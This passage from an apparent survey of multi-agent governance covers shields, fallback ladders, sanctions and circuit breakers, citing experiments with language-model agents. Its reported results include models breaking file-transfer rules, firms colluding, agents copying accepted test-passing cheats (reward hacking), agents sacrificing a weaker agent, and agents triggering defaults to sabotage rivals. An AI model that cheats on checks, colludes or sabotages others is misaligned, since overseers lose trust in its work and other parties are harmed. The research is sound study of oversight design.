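Brorholt and colleagues consider ten cars driving in a line, each of which must keep a safe distance from the car in front. No shield can guarantee this for one car alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. They solve the problem much as human drivers do, by designing each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. The assumptions run in one direction along the line, so the argument isn't circular.

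Separate shields are far quicker to compute than a central one. For a line of only three cars, computing a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. In a simplified version of the problem, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. But the designer has to find the right guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". Separate shields may also forbid combinations of actions that would be safe if the agents could coordinate.

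The proof also holds only if every controlled car runs its shield. If the cars belonged to different firms, a firm that switched off its shield would remove the guarantee that the car in front relies on. A central shield on a mandatory platform avoids this weakness because no firm can opt out.

### What an overridden agent learns

A shield that corrects one action wastes less than an owner who cancels the whole night, but it also deters less. Suppose the cluster's scheduler silently trims every oversized request to half the machines. An agent that asks for everything then gets a payoff of 2, the same as if it had asked for half, so it has no reason to ask for less. If the trimming fails while its partner asks for half, it gets 3. Under the detection formula, a default worth 2 sustains cooperation only if the owner catches every defection. A penalty of 1 for each trimmed request would reduce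 the required detection rate to one half.

Silent trimming does have one advantage over cancellation, which is that each agent still gets half when both ask for everything. As long as the scheduler works, the bad equilibrium does no damage, and the owner gets good outcomes even when the agents haven't learned to cooperate.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measures what happens when such a shield is later removed. In the experiment, an agent learned to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake against an already trained opponent. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision within the next few steps and blocked turns that were too dangerous. A strict version blocked any turn with more than a slight risk, while a lenient one allowed much riskier turns. Some versions also deducted 100 points from the agent for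 every turn they blocked.

After training, Könighofer and colleagues had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained unprotected had 43 fewer wins, while the others had between 143 and 208 fewer. An agent that never crashes during training gets no signal that a dangerous turn is worse than a safe one. Penalties for dangerous turns helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that an agent learns more from a crash than from a penalty for a turn that might lead to one several moves later.

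One study concludes that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in use. It tested a single learning agent in a simple game, so it can't show whether several agents that learn together would depend on a shield more or less. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalized their robots for unsafe actions to help them learn to avoid those actions, but reported their results with the shields in place. A deployer could test for dependence by running the agents in a simulation with the shield off, and should do so before moving them to a platform with a different fallback.

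### Steering agents to a chosen equilibrium

Some shields change how likely an agent is to take an action instead of blocking the action outright. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied shields of this kind in groups of agents. If an agent would choose action *a* with probability *π*(*a*), the shield multiplies that by the estimated probability *s*(*a*) that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

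*π*⁺(*a*) = *π*(*a*)*s*(*a*) / Σ over *b* of *π*(*b*)*s*(*b*).

Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, and the shield rates one as 90% safe and the other as 30% safe. The agent will then take the safer action 75% of the time. "Safe" can mean any behaviour the designer wants, including playing one equilibrium instead of another.

Chatterji and Acar tested this in the *stag hunt*, a standard game about trust. Two hunters get 5 each if both go after a stag and 2 each if both settle for a hare. A hunter who goes after the stag alone receives a penalty. In one equilibrium both hunt the stag, in another both settle for a hare, and in a third each hunter chooses at random, going after the stag 60% of the time.

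| Shield | Average payoff | How often the agents chose the stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1% |
| Steers towards the random equilibrium | 2.57 | 58% |
| Steers towards the stag | 5.00 | 100% |

The agents in the last row scored perfectly because their shield ruled out hares, leaving hunting the stag as the only action, much as in Tennenholtz's conventions. The random equilibrium is a better test because the agents could still choose either action. The shielded agents came close to the intended 60%, whereas unshielded agents never settled there. However, that equilibrium is worth barely half as much as hunting the stag together.

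In a grid version of the game, agents could also harvest plants for a small, reliable reward. Unshielded pairs caught almost no stags. A strong shield, which encouraged cooperation wherever the agents were, raised the catch to about 77 per episode. A weaker shield, which encouraged cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised the catch to about 13. It also raised the penalties for hunting alone from 5.5 to about 14, because the agents took more risks without always having a partner. Pushing agents only part of the way towards a better equilibrium can therefore leave many of them trying to cooperate without a partner.

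Shielding only some of the agents can change how the whole group behaves. In a game with five agents and a common fund, the group cooperated more as Chatterji and Acar shielded more agents. The effect was strongest when the agents shared parts of one neural network, so that what the shielded agents learned also changed the others. Cooperation increased even when the fund shrank the contributions and cooperating made everyone poorer. A shield steers agents towards whatever behavior its designer specified, so the designer has to know which equilibrium is good.

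The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the robots in the corridor. Each agent's behaviour is at least as safe on average as it would have been without the shield, but an individual action can still break the rule. This guarantee may be acceptable for encouraging cooperation, but not for preventing collisions.

### Fallback ladders

Shields need something to fall back on when every action the agent proposes is unsafe. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, set out a *fallback ladder* for robots, a series of responses that the system tries in order:

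1. **Stop.** The robot brakes in a way that engineers have checked in advance for every state in which it is supposed to operate.
2. **Recover.** It reverses to the last position from which it had a safe action.
3. **Replan.** It generates more candidate actions and looks less far ahead.
4. **Ask a human.** A person takes over by remote control, and the system saves a record of what happened.

A learned model ranks the robot's possible actions by their expected progress and risk, but it can't approve an action that the shield has rejected. In simulation, the full system failed to predict 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for a baseline. Since the learned model still misses some collisions, Zhong and colleagues rely on the fixed check and the ladder for safety. These protect the robot only from hazards in the shield's model, which might not include an unexpected load or an obstacle in a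 blind spot.

They also want developers to report how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, as well as its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. The strict shield in Snake had a milder form of this problem. It kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a crash, which gave the opponent time to eat its own apples and win.

Suppose one rule for the cluster lets through two harmful nights in a thousand and cancels ten, while another lets through one and cancels 400. The second rule would look better in a report that counted only harmful nights. The number of cancellations is also evidence of how the agents behave. If it stays high for months and few of the cancellations are false alarms, the agents are still proposing unsafe combinations and only the default is preventing damage. A low number is harder to interpret, since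 the agents may be complying or the monitoring may be missing what they do.

The ladder's order matters for agents with goals of their own. An agent loses very little if it is told to try again, so it may as well propose the unsafe action first. It loses more if it has to wait for a person, at least if it cares about finishing on time.

### Two ways to reach zero violations

Counting blocked attempts as well as violations can reveal differences that don't show up in the safety rate. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, counted both for language models in the first study from the POLIS research programme. In most of the study's 5,280 short episodes, a model planned work for an organisation called Alpha and held a restricted file. It could pass the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. The model was permitted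 to send the file to Beta only if Alpha approved or if the file's own rules allowed it to remove the sensitive parts first.

Sending the file to Beta always had a payoff of 10, and asking for approval, a compliant alternative, always had a payoff of 9. X lowered the payoff of staying inside Alpha from 10 to 8, then 5, then 2. Without any governance, violations rose from 0% to 20.8% of episodes, although a violation gained only 1 more than asking for approval. The instructions in this condition contained no rule against the transfer, so the figure measures how strongly the payoffs attracted the models, not how often they disobey.

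The main experiment compared six regimes, each in 384 episodes with four small or older models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. A brief written rule reduced violations from 12.0% to 7.0%. Two other regimes had no violations at all:

| | Detailed written rule | Software guard |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations** | 0 | 0 |
| **Episodes with a blocked attempt** | none | 51 |
| **Tasks completed within the rules** | 95.1% | 95.6% |

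With the detailed rule, the models never attempted a forbidden transfer. The guard checked each action against a record of permissions that the models could not alter, and it blocked attempts in 13% of episodes. This is about the same as the share of episodes with violations when there was no governance. The guard contained the models' choices without doing much to change them. Its instructions also told the models that they could choose another action after a refusal, so an attempt cost them almost nothing. (A guard that relies on information the agents can change may let violations through.)

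After a block, the model kept control and could use the rest of its six actions to find another route. It finished the task safely in 44 of the 51 blocked episodes. Halting the whole task would have prevented the same violations but lost those 44 results.

In the main experiment, the written rule had the advantage of preventing even attempted violations. But when X reworded the tasks, violations reappeared in 1.7% of episodes under the written rule and in none under the guard. Even zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. A deployer could use both, so that the guard blocks violations when the model fails to restrain itself, though X did not test that combination.

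The written rule succeeded, but a prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion in the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. X's rule may have worked better because it specified an alternative, asking for approval, that had almost as high a payoff as the violation. Firms that stop colluding may have no comparable alternative.

The POLIS study offers little evidence about equilibria. In the episodes about files, one planner made every decision, and the task ended as soon as the planner handed the file to a capable specialist, so it never had to predict what another agent would do.

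Only the remaining 960 episodes had several agents acting at once. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and software capped each request at 30, which the agents knew in some episodes but not in others. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were maximising their own payoff, none of 256 requested exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and seven did when it was visible. Among agents told to maximise everyone's total payoff, the number rose from two to 16. An added instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both figures to zero. Announcing the limit of the approved set can therefore lead some agents to choose that limit even when they need less.

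### What official guidance recommends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers fallbacks for groups of agents in more detail than the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate or IMDA. The Australian government commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published it in August 2026. The report offers a range of controls and leaves the choice to the deployer.

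When one organisation runs all the agents, Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks so that the system can return to the last good state. Human reviewers should have the authority to pause the work, withdraw access to tools and undo actions that have not yet taken effect. An agent that starts other agents should pass on any shutdown order, because those agents might otherwise keep running unnoticed. If it fails to do so, a time limit on each agent can still stop them.

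For the last step of the ladder, asking a human, Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, because people who have to approve too many requests stop examining them properly. When requests exceed that maximum, the system should slow down or pause less important agents. Organisations can also slip known errors into the queue to estimate what share the reviewers catch, and the cluster's owner could do the same.

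Fallbacks are harder to arrange when the agents belong to different organisations, since neither side can undo a completed transaction alone. Reid and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before a deal becomes final and an agreed procedure for disputes. For shared resources, they recommend *circuit breakers* that respond in stages as total use rises, first by limiting how fast agents can draw on the resource and eventually by pausing the whole system. In open environments, where agents meet unknown partners and share no common authority, nobody can impose such a default on everyone.

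Circuit breakers of this kind are group penalties, since a general pause also stops agents that used very little. Reid and colleagues add that the trigger conditions should be hidden so that agents can't exploit them. The experiment with the hidden cap gives this advice some support. But a default that agents don't know about can't deter them, and an agent that can't tell where the limit lies may cross it by accident. The cluster's owner could announce that excessive use will lead to a cancelled night and keep only the exact threshold secret. The owner would still have to tell honest firms how much they can safely request, for instance by publishing a limit somewhat below the real one.

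## What language-model agents do when the rule for failure changes

An owner that announces a penalty for excessive use must also choose a consequence rule, such as cancelling both bookings, cancelling only one firm's, or drawing lots. These rules block the same combinations of requests, but each gives the firms different reasons to prevent a failure. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Yujiao Chen compared five such rules in the same game.

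Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to pay a fixed amount, the threshold, into a common fund. If they reach it, every agent still in the game survives. If the fund is still short after the third round, none survives. The rules differ in what happens after a failed first or second round. An agent that leaves the game early forfeits whatever it still holds, so the others may no longer be able to reach the threshold. Elimination represents the shutdown or throttling of a real agent. Chen told the agents to survive and become the richest.

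| Rule | Who leaves after a failed round | Predicted problem |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody until the end, then everyone | Each agent waits for the others to pay |
| Random | One agent, by lot | Paying doesn't lower an agent's own risk, so agents save their resources |
| Vote | The agent with the most votes | Agents keep their resources to bargain with and neglect the fund |
| Poorest | The agent with the least left | The richer agents sacrifice the poorest |
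| Richest | The agent with the most left | Agents try not to be the richest, and each failure destroys a large reserve |

Suppose the agents start with 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. Agents 2 and 3 together have 11 units, enough to save everyone. But if nobody pays in the first round, the poorest rule eliminates agent 1, and the other two can still pay the 10 afterwards. No agent can do better by changing only its own first payment. Agent 1 can't reach the threshold with its single unit. If agent 2 paid in all 5 of its units, the fund would still be short and agent 2 would now be the poorest. When agent 1 is eliminated, the others lose the unit it could have paid in, but they avoid the risk of paying first.

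After the same round with no contributions, the richest rule would eliminate agent 3 and leave only 6 units, so nobody could survive. The random rule would leave enough units only if it eliminated agent 1. The all-or-nothing rule would keep all 12 units in play, but it has the same bad equilibrium as the cancelled night. Nobody can reach 10 alone, so an agent that expected the others to keep contributing nothing would have no reason to contribute.

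### What the seven models did

Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the 12 units with every threshold from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. Seven models played each context several times under each rule, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated. The last column shows how often the poorest rule eliminated a poorest agent.

| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest | Poorest agent eliminated |
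|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% | 63% |

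Each model's safest and least safe rules differed by 22 to 58 percentage points. The all-or-nothing rule was safest for six of the seven models, but GPT-5.1 still lost 23% of its agents under it. Gemini 3 Pro, the exception, lost 41% under that rule and did best under the richest rule, which was the worst for four other models. A deployer that chose its rule by testing one model could therefore pick the most harmful rule for another.

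The all-or-nothing rule also has an advantage unrelated to sharing the loss, because it gives the agents three rounds and all 12 units to work with. The other rules remove an agent and its resources after the first failure. The random, poorest and richest rules are easier to compare because they differ only in whom they eliminate. Eliminating the richest agent instead of the poorest cut Gemini 3 Pro's losses from 48% to 9% but raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 19% to 42%.

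The richest rule works best when the richest agent can reach the threshold alone, because it can then save itself by contributing enough. Gemini 3 Pro's agents often did this. GPT-4.1 mini's agents often tried to avoid being the richest instead, and the group fell just short. After such a failure, the remaining agents could cover the shortfall in only 33% of games, compared with 96% under the poorest rule.

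GPT-5.1 failed in ways Chen had predicted. In its failed games under the random rule, the agents wrote in about half of their first-round explanations that paying wouldn't reduce their own risk. Under the vote, the agents in failed games paid in only 5% of the threshold in the first round and kept the rest of their money to bargain with.

The poorest rule was never clearly the best for any model in any of the 228 contexts, although it does allow good outcomes. Chen simulated groups that always aimed for the most cooperative equilibrium but chose at random in 10% of their decisions, and these lost only 4% of their members under the poorest rule. The language models lost between 15% and 71%. Some of them deliberately sacrificed the poorest agent, though not always competently. One planned to contribute 12 units by itself once the poorest agent was gone, which was impossible because no agent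 held more than 10.

### Naming the agent that will lose

Chen then ran GPT-5.1 on 17 contexts with and without the sentence identifying which agent a failure will eliminate. In single-round games, the poorest rule eliminated a poorest agent 81% of the time with the sentence and 22% without it. Average payments rose from 29% to 129% of the threshold.

Chen concludes that naming the loser drives the behaviour, since the payoffs were identical. But the sentence that names the loser also gives the agents information. Without that information, a rich agent can't tell whether it is safe, so even a selfish one has a reason to pay. When Chen removed the dramatic language and kept the information, the rate in three-round games fell only from 87% to 84%. The agents' knowledge of the rule seems to have mattered far more than the rule's tone.

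Hiding the rule worked less well in three-round games, where the rate was still 65%. Many agents figured out the rule once they had seen who left. Hiding it also raised losses under the richest rule by 29 points, because the richest agent was no longer told that it had to pay to save itself.

On the cluster, the larger firm loses little from a failed night if the owner cancels only the smaller firm's booking. Not announcing this policy would help only until the firms had seen a few cancellations.

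The game leaves out a lot that could change these results. The agents can't talk or compensate one another, and an eliminated agent never returns. The instruction to become the richest also encourages sacrifice. Replacing it with a cooperative goal lowered GPT-5.1's sacrifice rate from 87% to 68%. Most of the seven models were small, and all are now old. Chen expects the method, but not the numbers, to carry over to real deployments, and recommends retesting a deployment's own agents whenever the model, prompt or rule changes.

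### Fines that grow with repetition

Eliminating an agent is a drastic response to one failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used sanctions that begin with a warning and become harsher if the behaviour continues. In their simulated markets, two firms choose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product falls as the firms make more of it. Each firm can earn more by concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

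A program checks the public figures for this division of the market. After a warning, it can fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspends the firm. Firms that return to competing can earn credits that reduce later fines.

The sanctions deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from 100 to 125 per round. A 35% fine then costs about 44, so it deters the firm if *p* is at least 57%. A 100% fine costs 125, so 20% is enough. As with a harsher default on the cluster, a larger fine can make up for weaker detection.

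| | No governance | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions reduced the average score in all six pairings of models, including pairs of different models, but the prohibition did not. With two GPT-5 Mini firms, the score rose from 2.93 without governance to 3.60 with the prohibition.

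Sanctions were still needed after they were announced. Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no sanction at all. Firms therefore often did what the program was designed to detect, and may have changed course only after being penalized. These sanctions differ from a default that deters so well that it never takes effect.

The collusion score also relies on the same kinds of figures that trigger the fines. A firm that learned to keep those figures low would look more competitive even if customers were no better off. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that the firms gained less from colluding, but the fines account for part of the drop.

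Sanctions may work worse when the agents have to impose them on each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a game in which four agents contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but the paper reports that it lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models tended to punish whoever had contributed most conspicuously, even before they had any history to respond to. Paying to punish others also produced the lowest payoffs in Ng and Shen's simulated market, so a deployer has good reason not to leave enforcement to the agents.

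### A rejected cheat can still spread

When a deployer penalises one agent, other agents may see both what it did and the penalty. Vaid (2026) studied what they learn from this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written only to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly.

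Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work.

Withdrawing the approval reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat and the reviewer's verdict, 59 still cheated.

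A rejection is a mild form of default, since the submission doesn't count. It was a poor deterrent here partly because honest agents had no better way to succeed, since correct code failed the faulty test and was automatically rejected too. Agents could also see code in the record that passed the test. The study is therefore weaker evidence about defaults that spare honest agents, but it shows that publishing a blocked attempt can teach other agents how to repeat it.

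Telling agents how their code would be checked led some to cheat even when they had no cheat to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and weren't told this, only 4 of 68 agents cheated. A deployer that announces its outcome function has to make sure the function rewards what the deployer wants.

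Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' next problem, but cheating did carry over when a single agent continued in the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of these agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record.

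Cheating depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

Programs applied the fines and labels in these experiments, whereas the penalties in *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) were only sentences added to a story. The paper builds 1,535 scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and each scenario has the structure of a simple game. In one prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Fifteen models chose an action for each side without knowing the other side's choice.

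When each model was paired with itself, the two choices together produced the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The rate was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma and 77% in Chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, the rate fell most for the most cooperative models, with Claude Opus 4.5 dropping from 88% to 67%.

Cobben and colleagues then tested five additions with six of the models. Without these additions, the models reached the highest total payoff in 62% of cases and a Nash equilibrium in 44%.

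| Added to the story | Change in equilibrium play |
|---|---|
| The other side says it will take the recommended action | +8 points |
| A contract binds the other side to take it | +10 points |
| Both sides face penalties for not taking it | −2 points |
| The other side offers to pay for it | −5 points |
| An independent mediator recommends it | −2 points |

All five additions made the best joint outcome more common, by amounts ranging from 3 points for the contract to 31 for the mediator. But the mediator in these stories only gives advice, which a selfish agent in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to follow. The large gain therefore shows how readily the models follow a recommendation, and is weak evidence about CoopEval's mediators.

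The small drop in equilibrium play under penalties also doesn't show whether the models responded correctly to the penalties, because Cobben and colleagues judged equilibrium by the payoffs of the original game. If a penalty is large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, an agent that cooperates because of it still counts as departing from equilibrium.

In Chicken, two of the additions made clashes more common, raising them from 6% of cases to 38% with the contract and 26% with the message. A side that knows its opponent must give way does best by standing firm. Both sides read this assurance about each other, so both often stood firm. A deployer that assures each agent that its partner will cooperate could cause the same kind of clash.

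### Aims, beliefs and wording

When agents don't behave as a designer predicted, the remedy depends on the reason. The agents may have different aims, so the payoffs the designer assumed are wrong. They may expect their partners to do something the designer didn't anticipate. Or their behaviour may change when the same choice is worded differently.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed experiments to distinguish between some of these reasons. They told each model that it was on a platform where every agent pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep and shuts down if it can't pay. The model then chose how to divide paid work between itself and another agent. For example, a model with 9 credits could earn the 1 credit it needed to avoid shutdown, or let the other agent earn 100.

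Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own and often accepted its own shutdown to keep another agent running. It behaved much the same when Perrault and Wilder told it that future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it wasn't cooperating to earn a good reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, gave other agents more when its choices were public, so at least some of its cooperation depended on what it expected to get back.

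An agent with Fable 5.1's aims would cooperate on the cluster without a default, as a strongly prosocial agent would, because it gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. But the aims a model shows in one setting may not hold in another, as Malenfant's results for the earlier Fable 5 suggest. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models' behaviour can change dramatically with how a task is framed.

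Shutdown may also be a weaker default than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown when this gave 10,000 extra credits to an agent described as its "continuation". It almost never did so when the agent was called a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the model cares about agents it regards as close to itself, but it is equally evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

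Mistaken beliefs better explain the clashes in Chicken. Each side's choice made sense given the promise that the other would give way, so the deployer might not need to change the payoff for giving way and could instead tell both sides about both contracts. Beliefs might also explain why Malenfant's larger teams looked up fewer dangers. If so, a promise to protect a lone cooperator should help more than a harsher default.

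To test whether wording affects agents' choices, an experimenter has to keep the payoffs and the information the same. Cobben and colleagues came close when they shuffled the order of the options in games where two agents only had to make matching choices. Before the shuffling, agents given explicit payoffs matched 85% of the time, partly because many picked whichever option came first. Shuffling lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average. If the cluster's owner wants agents to settle on the same arrangement when several are good, it should list the options in the same order for every agent.

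Removing the story had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, but in none of the same games when Cobben and colleagues showed it only the payoffs. This fits the low cooperation rates in CoopEval's unmodified games. Removing the story may change more than the wording, though, because a story about weapons or patients also involves people outside the game whose welfare may affect the model's choice. Adding the numbers while keeping the story is a cleaner comparison, and it made the best joint outcome 10.6 points less common across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

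Announcing a penalty can change how an agent understands a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required certified suppliers, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. Ten of the models always complied when the prompt stated the rule without mentioning a fine. When they added that a violation carried a $2,400 fine and that an audit was unlikely to catch it, compliance fell from 100% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% with Gemma 4 31B. Five models still complied every time.

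A company that cares only about cost has less reason to break the rule when there is a fine. Some models, however, seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule rather than treating the rule as an obligation. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The added sentence also stated that enforcement was weak, which the models might not have assumed otherwise, so their beliefs about enforcement may have affected their behaviour too.

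A deployer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If an agent keeps asking for the whole cluster, the owner could first make the idle night worse for the agent, then show it that its partner has already asked for half, and then rephrase the rule. If only the new phrasing helps, the owner should be wary of relying on that wording, since violations reappeared under X's written rule when the tasks were reworded.

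## Agents that trigger the default on purpose

An agent that keeps asking for the whole cluster may understand the rule and want the owner to cancel the night. When the owner approves only mutual cooperation, either agent can force a cancellation by asking for everything, whatever its partner requests. In general, any agent with an action that appears in no approved combination can impose the default on all the others. On a cluster shared by twenty firms, one firm that wants an idle night can stop work for all twenty.

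### Why an agent would want the default

The simplest reason for an agent to trigger the default is that it prefers that outcome, perhaps only for one night. Suppose each firm pays 1 unit for its booking, and the owner refunds the money if it cancels. One evening, the data that firm 1 needs doesn't arrive, so firm 1 has no use for its half of the cluster. Its agent can get the money back by asking for the whole cluster, but firm 2 then loses a night's work. Tests on ordinary nights would not reveal this preference.

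An agent may also accept a loss because a rival will lose more. Suppose firm 2 has an urgent deadline in the morning and firm 1 has nothing urgent.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner accepts both bookings** | 2 | 2 |
| **The owner cancels the night** | 1 | −4 |
| **Loss from the cancellation** | 1 | 6 |

On these figures alone, firm 1 should cooperate. But if the firms compete for the same customers, firm 1 might gain a quarter of a unit for every unit that firm 2 loses. A cancelled night then brings firm 1 a gain of 1.5 for a loss of 1. Unlike the spiteful firm that lost as much as its rival, firm 1 will sabotage the night if it cares more than a sixth as much about its rival's losses as about its own. (Firm 1 might also profit from merely threatening to do it, since the deadline has worsened firm 2's disagreement point.)

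Agents can trigger a default that none of them wants because each expects the others to trigger it. Suppose the owner stops taking bookings and lets each firm start machines when it likes. The cooling system can handle 14 machines at once, so the owner checks every hour and closes the cluster until morning if more than 14 are running. Each firm has 40 machine-hours of work and normally runs 5 machines for eight hours. An agent that expects an early closure runs 10 machines instead, so at least 15 run in total and the owner closes the cluster at the first check. The table shows how many machine-hours of work each firm completes.

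| | Agent 2 keeps its normal pace | Agent 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps its normal pace** | 40, 40 | 5, 10 |
| **Agent 1 hurries** | 10, 5 | 10, 10 |

It is an equilibrium for all the agents to rush, and also for all of them to keep the normal pace. With two firms, an agent does better to keep the normal pace if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that its partner will too, so only a strong fear would start the rush. If there were twenty firms and a single hasty one could still close the cluster, an agent would need to be about 90% sure that each of the other nineteen would keep the normal pace before doing so itself.

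Circuit breakers on stock exchanges and atomic swaps between blockchains are automatic defaults with long records of use by people with money at stake. These records are evidence of what such rules do among strategic traders, both human and automated, but not of how language-model agents behave.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far. The American rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of the shares of 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

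The exchanges adopted the first version of the market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes its first use, in October 1997. The Dow fell 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow took only 24 minutes to fall to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low, and that setting them so close together may have added to the selling after the first halt.

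In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with thresholds only two percentage points apart. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule. On 7 January it fell 5% within twelve minutes of the opening. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it reached 7% two minutes after the halt ended, so the market closed after about 14 minutes of trading.

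That night the Chinese regulator suspended the rule. It said the breaker had a "magnet effect", meaning that investors sold faster as the index approached a threshold, but was not the main cause of the falls. Investors were also worried that week because the yuan had weakened sharply and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times during the previous summer alone.

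### Why a nearing halt speeds up selling

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which a magnet effect arises even though nobody panics or tries to cause a halt. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describe two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

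Nobody can sell during a trading halt, so an optimist with borrowed money could be ruined if bad news arrived before the market reopened. No optimist is therefore willing to enter the halt in debt. Pessimists must then hold some of the shares, so the price must fall to what they think a share is worth, however little of the market's wealth they own. Optimists foresee this and start selling before the price reaches the halt threshold, which brings the halt closer.

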